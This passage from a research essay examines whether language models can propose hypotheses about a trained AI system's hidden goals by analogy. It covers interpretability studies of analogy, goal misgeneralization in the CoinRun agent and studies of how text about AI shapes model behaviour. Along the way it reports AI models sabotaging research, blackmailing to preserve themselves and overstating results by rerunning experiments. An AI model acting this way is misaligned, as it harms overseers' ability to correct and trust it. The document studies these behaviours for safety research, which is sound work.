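Opiełka and colleagues provide the best support for this. They tested four models with up to 72 billion parameters on seven kinds of relation, including opposites and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open questions in English and in another language, and in multiple-choice questions. They used patching to find the heads with the greatest effect on the answers. Separately, they looked for heads whose activity depended on the relation and not on the format of the question. If the models used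 their most abstract representations to answer, the two searches should have found many of the same heads. In the two largest models, the top ten heads from each search had none in common, and the top twenty had at most one.

The difference mattered when Opiełka and colleagues used these heads to steer a model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Left alone, the model favoured the French translation. The researchers then added activity that they had recorded from one set of heads while the model was working on opposites:

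| Heads that supplied the activity | Recorded on open English questions | Recorded on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with most effect on answers | "sweet" rises 56 points | an opening bracket rises 53 points |
| Those least tied to format | "sweet" rises 49 points | "sweet" rises 35 points |

The attention heads with the most effect on answers evidently encoded something like "opposites, in multiple-choice form", including the bracket used in that format. The more abstract heads encoded "opposites" whether or not the question was multiple-choice, but they could only strengthen a relation already in the prompt, not get the model to start using a new one.

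This complicates the finding by Yang and colleagues that their symbolic induction heads were largely answer-driving heads (a correlation of 0.82). They varied the words but not the format, so a head may be abstract with respect to words and still depend on format. More examples may help, since *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Opiełka and colleagues, reports that representations depended less on format when the prompt contained more examples.

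The third position would explain why a model can solve a puzzle in one form and fail when the blank moves or the order of the options changes. On a more charitable reading of the same results, the abstract heads might detect the relation and pass it to other heads that produce an answer in the required format. The second group's dependence on format would then not be a weakness. Opiełka and colleagues consider this possible, but think it equally possible that the abstract heads are a backup that plays little part. It could help to test whether the abstract heads still represent the relation when a model fails on a shuffled alphabet or a far analogy, but no one appears to have done this. Until then, researchers who want analogies from a model have some reason to ask the question in several forms.

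### From open models to the strongest ones

Outside researchers can't probe or patch most of the strongest commercial models because they lack access to the models' internal activity. The largest models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 15 billion. The weaknesses of small models may not persist in large ones, since GPT-5.2 ranked stories better than the small Llama models did.

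The basic mechanism probably carries over to the strongest models. Yang and colleagues' circuit appears in models from several developers, and Li and Webb found that varied training data encouraged its first step. With a vocabulary of 100 items, their test of abstract roles succeeded 5% of the time in networks that had learned two rules and 95% of the time in networks that had learned ten. Abstract roles also developed in networks without attention heads, so they don't seem to depend on one design. The strongest models have learned from extremely varied text, so they should have had the opportunity to develop something similar. This is an inference, because Li and Webb's networks reproduced only part of the circuit, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how such learning happens in large models.

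The findings about failures may apply less well to the strongest models. These experiments mostly examined how a model produces its next word or a short answer, but the strongest models usually reason at length first. Once a model has written "the relation is author of", it can read the relation from its own text and no longer has to pass it through its internal representation of the word "as". Long reasoning might therefore avoid some of the errors that Lee and colleagues repaired by patching.

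None of these experiments looked at recall of a source, because the researchers always chose the things to be compared.

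## Arguments for and against trusting a model to propose goals by analogy

No experiment on analogy has settled whether a model could find a useful analogy for an AI system whose goal is unknown. Researchers might still have good reason to ask a model for hypotheses about the goal, depending on whether they would trust those hypotheses to be true, to be worth testing, or to include every important possibility. A list of hypotheses can be worth testing even if most of them are wrong, and it can omit the right answer even if all of them are sensible.

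Philosophers make a similar distinction about abduction, reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) separate generating hypotheses from selecting the best one. They quote Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave abduction its logical form and held that it "merely suggests that something may be". On his view, a good analogy gives researchers reason to suspect that a system has a certain goal, but they need other evidence before they believe it. Models' ability to infer hidden explanations for observed behaviour is also poorly understood, according to Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*.

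Trusting a list to be complete is the most demanding of the three, because the list does not show what it leaves out. The AI developer Anthropic reports, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The auditors may have considered such behaviour and failed to trigger it, so this was not necessarily an unconceived alternative. But the lack of a warning from the audits evidently did not guarantee that such severe misalignment was absent.

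### Turtle hatchlings and the CoinRun agent

The following example is an illustration, worked out with hindsight, and is not evidence that a model would think of it. Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is normally the sea, which reflects the light of the moon and stars. Where lamps shine behind the beach, many hatchlings crawl inland instead. The CoinRun agent, which kept going right after researchers moved the coin, fits the same description:

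| Turtle hatchlings | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
| Evolution favours hatchlings that reach the sea | Training rewards an agent that reaches the coin |
| The sea was normally the brightest direction | The coin was always at the right-hand end |
| Lamps make the land brighter than the sea | Researchers move the coin elsewhere |
| Hatchlings crawl towards the lamps | The agent carries on to the right |

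The mapping is imperfect, since lamps move the cue while the researchers moved the target, but a connected set of relations carries over. In both cases, a cue accompanied the target during selection, and the system follows the cue once the two are separated. An investigator can therefore hypothesize that a system follows a cue, and test this by separating the target from whatever used to accompany it.

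The analogy does not identify the cue. For turtles it is brightness, but anyone who carried that detail over would waste time looking for an agent attracted to bright pixels. To find the candidates in CoinRun, someone has to examine the training levels and notice that the coin was always on the right and always beside a wall. There may be many such features. If ten of them accompanied success in every level, there would be ten hypotheses about a single cue and

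$$2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

about one or more cues together. An analogy can therefore supply a sound form of hypothesis and still leave most of the search to be done.

A more detailed source analogy can narrow down the form a wrong goal might take. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine two cleaning robots that both do well in training. One values sweeping dusty floors, so when it gets the chance it scatters the dust and sweeps again. The other values dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. The first robot cleans the floor as a side effect of pursuing the wrong goal, while the second cleans it as a means to the wrong goal. Both follow a cue, but an investigator would need different tests to catch them.

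The turtle example also leaves open whether the agent has a goal at all. A hatchling may only have a reflex that turns it towards light. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that searches for actions that serve some objective from one that follows rules that worked in training. They point out that even a bottle cap behaves as if its goal were to keep water in the bottle. "It goes right" could describe either kind of system, and the difference matters in unfamiliar situations, because a system that searches may find new ways to achieve its objective.

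### Why an unreliable proposer could still help

The strength of language models as proposers is their breadth. An engineer who knows reinforcement learning well may know nothing about turtles, whereas a model has been exposed to biology, economics and law as well as computing. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* that language models could help scientists explore possible hypotheses because they can process the language in which people record their science. They were discussing fundamental science, so applying their point to the goals of AI systems is an inference. The advantage is also only potential, since the earlier experiments gave little evidence that models recall distant sources without help.

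A proposer does not have to be right very often if testing is cheap. Let $p$ be the chance that a hypothesis is true, $V$ the value of discovering that it is, and $c$ the cost of the test. Roughly speaking, the test is worth running when

$$pV > c$$

A hypothesis with a 2% chance of being true is worth a day of testing if finding the goal would be worth more than 50 days of work. In CoinRun, researchers could test the wall hypothesis by building new levels. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, recommends a similar policy for systems that look for the same mathematics in different sciences: "Generate candidates aggressively; verify them mercilessly." If no candidate passes verification, the system should report that it has found nothing.

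The argument depends on tests being reliable as well as cheap. Suppose a model proposes 100 goals, of which two are true, and that a test detects a true one 90% of the time but also passes 5% of the false ones. On average, 1.8 true hypotheses and 4.9 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes is still more likely to be false than true:

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 4.9} \approx 0.27$$

A second, independent test of a proposed goal would help a great deal. But tests on a large language model may take a lot of work and may not be independent, particularly if the goal affects behaviour only in rare situations. CoinRun is easier to test because researchers could rebuild the agent's whole environment.

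A model can also be useful just by adding hypotheses to a list that people have already made. Suppose researchers overlook the right goal in 30% of cases and a poor model overlooks it in 80%. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it in only 24% of cases, so even this model would help a little. If the model finds only goals that the researchers had already listed, the figure stays at 30%. The benefit therefore depends on how much their oversights overlap.

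A model's suggestions could even make things worse if they discourage people from thinking of their own. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students offered fewer other solutions when they had a useful analogy. Nobody seems to have checked for this effect with goal hypotheses, but researchers could guard against it by listing their own before they look at the model's.

### A search narrowed by past hypotheses

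A model learns mostly from ideas that people have already written down, which may narrow its search as well as inform it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, describes how physicists were so confident in Newton's theory that they attributed a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. The analogy was strong, since astronomers had recently found Neptune by its effect on the orbit of Uranus. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the shift. Zahavy suspects that an AI system designed to find the simplest change to existing theory would also have proposed a new planet.

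In AI safety, the counterpart might be a model that explains every puzzling system by the evolution analogy or by a desire for power, because the literature does. This is an inference, but Zenil and colleagues similarly worry that the available representations of knowledge in science are biased towards limited human understanding. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that when models chose their own goals in a learning task, none matched the full range of human exploration. This evidence is indirect, because choosing a goal is different from guessing someone else's, and whether models' ideas are novel would need to be measured directly.

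A narrow search is mainly a reason to doubt that the list of hypotheses is complete. It is only a weak reason not to test a given hypothesis, since ideas usually become familiar for a reason. The CoinRun agent, for example, behaved much as one would expect from the familiar analogy with evolution.

### What models learn from text about AI

Most of the text that models learn from is by and about people. Some of the rest is about AI, and much of that is fiction or warnings. A model that draws on this text might propose goals that are too human or too sinister, such as revenge or self-preservation, and overlook dull ones, such as moving to the right.

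In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI shapes how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

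Each model then received thousands of scenarios in which it was an AI assistant and had to choose between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
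|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly influenced the models' answers, but unevenly. Stories of good behaviour had a large effect in both sets of situations, while extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect in one set and none in the other. Tice and colleagues then trained all four versions to act as assistants, and the difference between the first and last versions persisted. After this training, however, the version trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

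This evidence is the most relevant to the worry about goal hypotheses, because the questions measured how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. But the models were small, answered as the assistant, and had only two actions to choose from. Similar text might also bias an open-ended list of another system's possible goals, but this is an inference.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a related effect in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could sabotage research to get its way, and it did so more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They argue that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on expectations about AI that it most likely learned from science fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories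 about admirable AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Euronews (2026) quotes a public statement in which Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation".

The effect of the name may matter for auditing. A model that has learned to predict good behaviour from "Claude" may still predict bad behaviour from an unnamed system, and investigators nearly always ask a model about a system other than itself. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this, but one could easily do so by describing the same behaviour under several names and comparing the goals a model proposes.

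Human text could also bias a model in the opposite direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that authors usually present actions that their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns their values. Such a model might suggest harmless goals too readily. Technical writing does not solve the problem, because it increasingly describes AI in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found such language becoming more common in computer-science abstracts.

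A hypothesis that a model proposes by analogy can still be true, since some systems may really try to preserve themselves. But researchers should not treat how often a model suggests a goal as the probability that a system has it. They could also ask the model to draw analogies from sources that involve neither people nor AI, such as turtles, although nobody appears to have tested whether this produces a better list of hypotheses.

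### Shared blind spots

Asking several models for hypotheses looks like a simple way to fill the gaps, but it works only if they have different gaps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, for example that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. If the models' error rates are $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of shared errors is

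$$ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises when the models tend to fail on the same claims.

The formula applies to any two sources of error, including two models that may each overlook a system's goal. If each model overlooked the goal in 30% of cases and their oversights were independent, both would overlook it in 9% of cases. That figure would rise to about 17% with a correlation of 0.36, and to about 14% with a correlation of 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for models from the same family and from different families, respectively, when they used one kind of simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity.

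Combining model families therefore helps less than one might hope. In the study of 15 open models, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a better reason for choosing a model than its family. These results concern factual claims, and oversights about goals could be more or less correlated.

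The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to answers from models similar to them. If one model proposed goals and a similar one chose which to test, the second might pick the goals the first would rank highest and reject the unusual ones that people most needed.

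The worry is greater when the proposer resembles the system under study. If both learned from the same text, they may rely on the same cue, so the proposer might describe the system as succeeding when it is only following that cue. A proposer that shared the system's hidden goal might even have a reason to leave it off the list. But a similar model might also be good at guessing where the tendencies they share would lead. Both possibilities are inferences, because Gorbett and colleagues compared two judges of fixed claims and did not have one model explain another's behaviour.

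When models share blind spots, their agreement is weak evidence that a list of goals is complete. If five models return the same five goals, there may be no others to find, or the models may have missed the same ones because they were trained on the same text. The hypotheses on the list may still be worth testing.

### The dispute over evolution

People have tried to understand AI systems by analogy, and they disagree about whether it has helped. The most prominent case is evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues use to introduce the idea that a trained system may pursue something other than its training objective. They also explain why this might happen. People can seek food and avoid pain more easily than they can pursue genetic fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.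 Training might favour simple substitutes for reward because they spare a system similar calculations.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they do not expect the comparison between evolution and machine learning to survive intense scrutiny, and call it "an evocative analogy" that is to some extent an existence proof. Evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this will happen in machine learning. They also note that evolution shapes brains indirectly, through DNA, which early humans could not perceive, whereas machine learning adjusts a network's parameters directly, and that a network may receive much more information about its objective than early humans had about their genes.

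Critics of AI-risk analogies object that people choose them selectively and then mistake them for arguments. Comparing an AI system to a chimpanzee raised by people makes it sound dangerous, and comparing it to a golden retriever makes it sound safe, but neither comparison is based on a model of how AI works. Similarly, a person could compare training to what a human learns in a lifetime instead of to evolution. The critics add that modern humans are more like a new system with different training than the ancestral system in a new environment, because each generation learns afresh.

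That last objection counts against the comparison with humans, but much less against the one with turtles. A hatchling has had almost no time to learn anything before it encounters the lamps, so its response to light was presumably already in place. The CoinRun agent was likewise a single system, already trained when it encountered new levels. A model that proposed the turtles as a source would therefore have found a closer match than the standard comparison with humans, at least in this respect.

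Defenders of analogies reply that a comparison quickly reveals where two people disagree, and that direct predictions about future AI often rest on intuition too. Some suggest presenting each analogy alongside a rival one. Both sides agree that an analogy is weak evidence that a claim is true but can illustrate a possibility, which is enough to suggest a test.

The complaint about selectivity is more serious for anyone who wants a complete list or an estimate of how likely a goal is. The critics recommend looking for all the relevant cases, including those that support the opposite conclusion. Extending this advice to goal hypotheses is again an inference, but it would mean asking a model for systems that kept pursuing the target after the cue had moved, as well as systems that followed the cue. A model can produce many such cases quickly, but someone would still have to check that they were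 real and relevant.

### Does forming a hypothesis require a body?

A more fundamental objection is that language models cannot form truly new hypotheses. Zahavy argues this from Einstein's work on gravity. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist releases seem to fall exactly as they would on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He had few unexplained observations and could not deduce the principle from existing theory. On Zahavy's account, he reached it by simulating a bodily experience. A language model could derive the consequences of such a principle once given it, but has no physical experience from which to form one. Zahavy therefore calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step and proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

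Farmer replied in August 2026 that a body is only one way to reach a hypothesis. People also discover things by redescribing a problem so that its structure becomes visible, and a model can use the diagrams and equations that scientists with bodies have made. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also rejects the need for a body but accepts that symbols must get their meaning from somewhere.

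The main evidence in Farmer's reply is a July 2026 session with the model Claude Fable 5. The model received a figure about the lasting traces of gravitational waves and was told to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources. Nobody named another field. The model noticed that part of the figure followed a drawing convention from maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in between. It then proposed that the central equations in the two fields were equivalent, and calculations supported this.

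This looks like recall of a distant source, which few of the earlier experiments tested. But a person had supplied the strategy of looking for similar images, the figure contained equations as well as pictures, and the first checks took place in the same project as the discovery. Farmer presents the case only as a counterexample to the claim that such a step is impossible. A planned test with 30 figures, some designed to look alike without sharing any mathematics, had not yet been run.

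Neither argument settles much about goal hypotheses. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says other fields would need a different kind of simulation. The CoinRun agent's world is a computer game, which an AI system can enter and change without a body. The hypothesis "it follows a cue" is also based on an old idea, so a model could suggest it even if Zahavy is right about new principles. The objection would matter more for a system with a goal unlike anything people have described.

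Farmer's reply applies only to hypotheses that two structures are mathematically the same. Farmer explicitly excludes hypotheses about causes and mechanisms, which seem to include goal hypotheses, because a goal hypothesis proposes what is producing a system's behaviour.

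## Whether models' analogies produce new hypotheses

An idea can be new to the person who asked for it, to a field, or to everyone. An investigator studying an AI system often needs only the first kind, a hypothesis about the system's goals that isn't already on the investigator's own list. Most experiments instead measure whether a model's ideas differ from one another or from published work, and none of them is about the goals of AI systems.

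One known obstacle is mode collapse, a model's tendency to return a few similar ideas when asked for many. For example, a model asked repeatedly how to solve a biology problem may keep suggesting AlphaFold2, the best-known program for predicting protein shapes. Analogy might help by directing the model to other fields.

### Borrowing a solution from another field

Andrew Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, tested this with a method that prompts a model twice. In the first prompt, the model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, following Gentner's definitions, and builds an analogy with a problem in another field. The analogy may leave out some of the original relations. In the second, the model uses the analogy to look for a technique from the other field that might solve the original problem.

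One of the analogies connects brain signals with earthquakes:

| Brain | Earth |
|---|---|
| Sources of neural activity | Points where earthquakes start |
| Brain tissue | Crust and mantle |
| Electrical signals | Seismic waves |

In both cases, sources inside a body send out signals, the signals weaken as they pass through uneven material, and sensors outside record a mixture of them. The model went on to propose the double-difference algorithm, which seismologists use to locate earthquakes. If waves from two neighbouring earthquakes reach the same station at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ after they start, the algorithm adjusts the estimated locations to make this quantity small:

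$$(t_1 - t_2)_{\text{observed}} - (t_1 - t_2)_{\text{predicted}}$$

The two waves pass through nearly the same rock, so errors from not knowing how fast waves travel through it mostly cancel out.

The example also shows how an attractive mapping can fail. The three shared relations are real, but the algorithm also needs travel times to compare, and there are no useful ones in the brain because electrical signals spread through the head almost instantly. An engineer might still be able to use the idea of comparing neighbouring sources, but not the algorithm as it stands.

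Andrew Shen and colleagues took 50 biomedical problems from published papers and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the analogy method with two simpler ones. In the first, they just told the model to find a solution. In the second, the model named some other fields and then looked for a solution in one of them, without building an analogy. The second comparison is more informative because that method, like the analogy method, used other fields and took two requests.

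### Counting distinct ideas

To measure variety, Andrew Shen and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a collection. A program first rates how similar each pair of ideas is, with 1 meaning identical. For $n$ ideas, these ratings form an $n \times n$ table. Dividing the table by $n$ and finding its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, gives the score:

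$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Two identical ideas score 1, two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4, and two ideas with nothing in common score 2. A list of 150 ideas could therefore score anything from 1 to 150.

The three models together produced 150 solutions to each problem with each method. These are the average scores:

| Method | Distinct solutions | Distinct fields |
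|---|---|---|
| Find a solution | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Find a solution in another field | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Build an analogy first | about 16 | about 5.7 |

Telling the models to look in other fields hardly increased the number of fields they used, whereas building an analogy doubled it. Even so, 150 solutions amounted to only about 16 distinct ideas. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers, which are probably too low because a program that compares meanings will find some similarity between any two solutions to the same problem.

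The analogies also led to more novel solutions. For each solution, a program searched for related papers, and a model judged from the ten most relevant whether anyone had already applied that solution to that problem. Claude's solutions counted as novel 1.6% of the time with the simplest method, 21.6% when it looked in other fields, and 50.4% when it built an analogy. With analogies, the figure was about 59% for GPT-5.2 and 69% for Gemini.

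A bad idea can easily pass this test, since researchers seldom publish papers about methods that obviously don't suit a problem. Andrew Shen and colleagues therefore also asked four biomedical AI researchers to compare 50 analogy-based solutions with 50 from the method that looked in other fields. The researchers found the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time, but considered it a reasonable approach 67% of the time, compared with 86% for the other solution. The 67% is a generous figure, because the instructions allowed them to call a solution reasonable even if it needed changes before use. The researchers also agreed about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

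It is less clear whether the analogies themselves were better. The evidence that the method finds distant analogies is much stronger than the evidence that it finds meaningful ones. A model rated its analogies as drawing on more distant fields than those from other methods, and people mostly agreed. The model's ratings of how meaningful the correspondences were differed little between methods. People agreed with those ratings only 60% of the time and did not agree with one another.

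### Four biomedical trials

Andrew Shen and colleagues then tried out one promising solution for each of four problems, with a coding agent doing most of the programming.

| Problem | Analogy | Method borrowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers respond differently to the same economic policy | Statistical models of mixed populations | Combined with an existing method, cut the error in the predicted range of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 |
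| Find out which cells signal to each other | A radio receiver picks a signal out of noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat all 14 existing methods on one of two measures |
| Measure how the two halves of a mouse's brain interact | Traffic flows through a communications network | A way to find causes in data recorded over time | Agreed well with the published method (correlation 0.729) |
| Predict the properties of short strands of genetic material | A chess piece is worth more on some squares than others | Tables of values by position | Improved a simple model on five of six datasets in one test and all six in another |

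These are real successes, and the chess analogy seems especially far from obvious. But the trials covered only four selected solutions, so they do not show how often such analogies work. Andrew Shen and colleagues also did not test solutions from the simpler methods, which might have done as well. Mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios are general tools that a specialist could have thought of without an analogy to economics or radio. Used alone, the mixture model was much worse than the existing method at predicting which genes' activity would change.

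For the trials, the researchers replaced the model in the search step with Perplexity Deep Research, a web search tool, because it was less likely to invent sources and code. Anyone who asks a model for analogies to an AI system would need a similar safeguard, since an invented fact about the analogy's source could make a false analogy look convincing.

A larger gap separates these trials from goal hypotheses. In each trial, people had stated the problem and could measure whether a solution worked. Andrew Shen and colleagues describe this task as more constrained than generating hypotheses. An investigator watching the CoinRun agent run past the coin has to explain an observation rather than improve a method. A borrowed method can also work even if the analogy behind it is loose. The mixture model needs cells to fall into groups, but they don't have to resemble consumers in other ways. But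 a goal hypothesis has to be at least roughly true of the system to help predict its behaviour.

### Ten analogies on two subjects

A second study, by a different Shen, had less encouraging results. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Yuanhao Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short texts, including literary metaphors and sentences from AnaloBench, and asked for ten varied analogies to each. Another model then grouped the analogies by subject, and each set of ten covered only about two subjects on average. Grok 4.5 had the most variety, averaging 3.5 subjects, while Qwen3-8B averaged fewer than two. Given a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", for instance, the models repeatedly used subjects such as a book or a quiet river.

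Different models also tended to make similar choices. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues compared the models' output using a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from different companies, scored 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from GPT-5.2 and Claude. Still, the overlap adds to the earlier reasons to doubt that several models will produce the ideas that each one misses.

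Forcing more variety usually lowered quality. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues tested five small open models with various prompts and ways of making the model choose less probable words. For Phi-4-mini, the method that produced the most variety reduced average quality from 4.28 to 3.80 on a five-point scale. For Mistral 7B, one method lowered quality by only 0.11, but it also added very little variety, raising the average number of subjects from 1.97 to 2.27.

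The two studies make different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. Andrew Shen and colleagues showed that building an analogy gives more variety than simpler methods do, but their 150 analogies per problem still came from fewer than six distinct fields by the Vendi score. It is therefore not surprising that ten analogies to a sentence would cover about two fields.

The tasks also differ, because a research problem has many parts and relations from which a model can build different analogies, while a proverb usually makes only one point. Andrew Shen's method also required the model to write out the relations before it chose another field. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues found some evidence, though weak, that focusing on relations makes analogies more varied. Their models produced more varied analogies when told to keep the relations and change the subject than when given a plain request,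 even though neither prompt asked for variety.

As variety increased, quality scores fell in one study, and people judged fewer of the solutions reasonable in the other. For someone collecting goal hypotheses, this drop in quality may be acceptable if bad suggestions are easy to reject. A description of an AI system's training and behaviour is also more like a research problem than like a proverb, so listing its parts and relations first might produce a wider range of hypotheses, though nobody appears to have tried this.

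### Picking out the right hypothesis

A longer list of hypotheses is more useful if the good ones can be identified. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested whether models could pick out the hypothesis that experts had pursued. For each of 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines, they gave a model the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, consisting of the experts' hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives.

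When asked to name the five most plausible hypotheses in order, GPT-5 put the experts' hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The experts' hypothesis was in GPT-5's top five for 41.7% of the papers, compared with 31% for guessing.

Rajwal and colleagues did better without asking a model to judge anything. They had smaller open models read the background and question, and calculated how probable each model found the words of each hypothesis. For a hypothesis $h$ made up of $n$ words or pieces of words $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score is

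$$S(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{background, question}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The lowest-scoring hypothesis is the one most predictable to the model. Across seven models, the experts' hypothesis had the lowest score 33% of the time. The highest result, 53.1%, came from using a variant of the score with a model of only a billion parameters. This was the best of 14 combinations of model and score, and Rajwal and colleagues warn that singling it out after seeing the results exaggerates how well it works.

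The low score for GPT-5 comes from a single prompt, so a better one might have helped. The higher scores may only reflect that the experts' hypotheses were better written than the alternatives, which a small model could detect without understanding the science. Choosing the least surprising hypothesis would also be a poor way to find an unconceived alternative, because such an alternative is likely to be surprising to a model trained on what people have already written.

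Evidence from AI safety is not much more encouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, whereas Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although with so few pairs each model's score could be off by about ten points. Judging proposals and judging explanations both require a sense of which ideas are promising, though the tasks differ.

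Models may also rate bad ideas too highly. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,099 machine-learning proposals rated by human reviewers, and later work cites the study as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. Training may help, since *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that models can learn from researchers' collective reactions to judge and propose ideas with more impact. But a model trained that way would learn what a community tends to value, which may not include hypotheses the community has overlooked.

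### New ideas in AI research

Several recent studies have tested whether models produce new ideas in AI research, the field closest to the study of AI systems' goals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at about 18% of the level at which the papers matched one another. The models often chose the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Making the collection of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

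Zhong and colleagues tested whether the models' proposals that match no human paper are good ideas that people have missed. Experts reviewed proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and on average they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. A few of those proposals could still have been excellent, and several of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

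Stronger models have also struggled to invent methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) summarise an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to develop a new way to train language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

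Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and they barely acknowledged in their reports the existing work they had drawn on. An investigator therefore shouldn't rely on a model's statement that a hypothesis is new or that a test supports it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human invention, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The experiment involved only one invention, so it can't show how often models would succeed with others.

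Models can nevertheless be very good at research without inventing much. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem, although the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.37).

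Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Some adjusted a known recipe, others combined known parts or changed one of them, and none contained an invented part. They also found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. But the human experts had not invented anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed a part. Perhaps these problems did not require invention, or 40 hours of processor time was too little for it.

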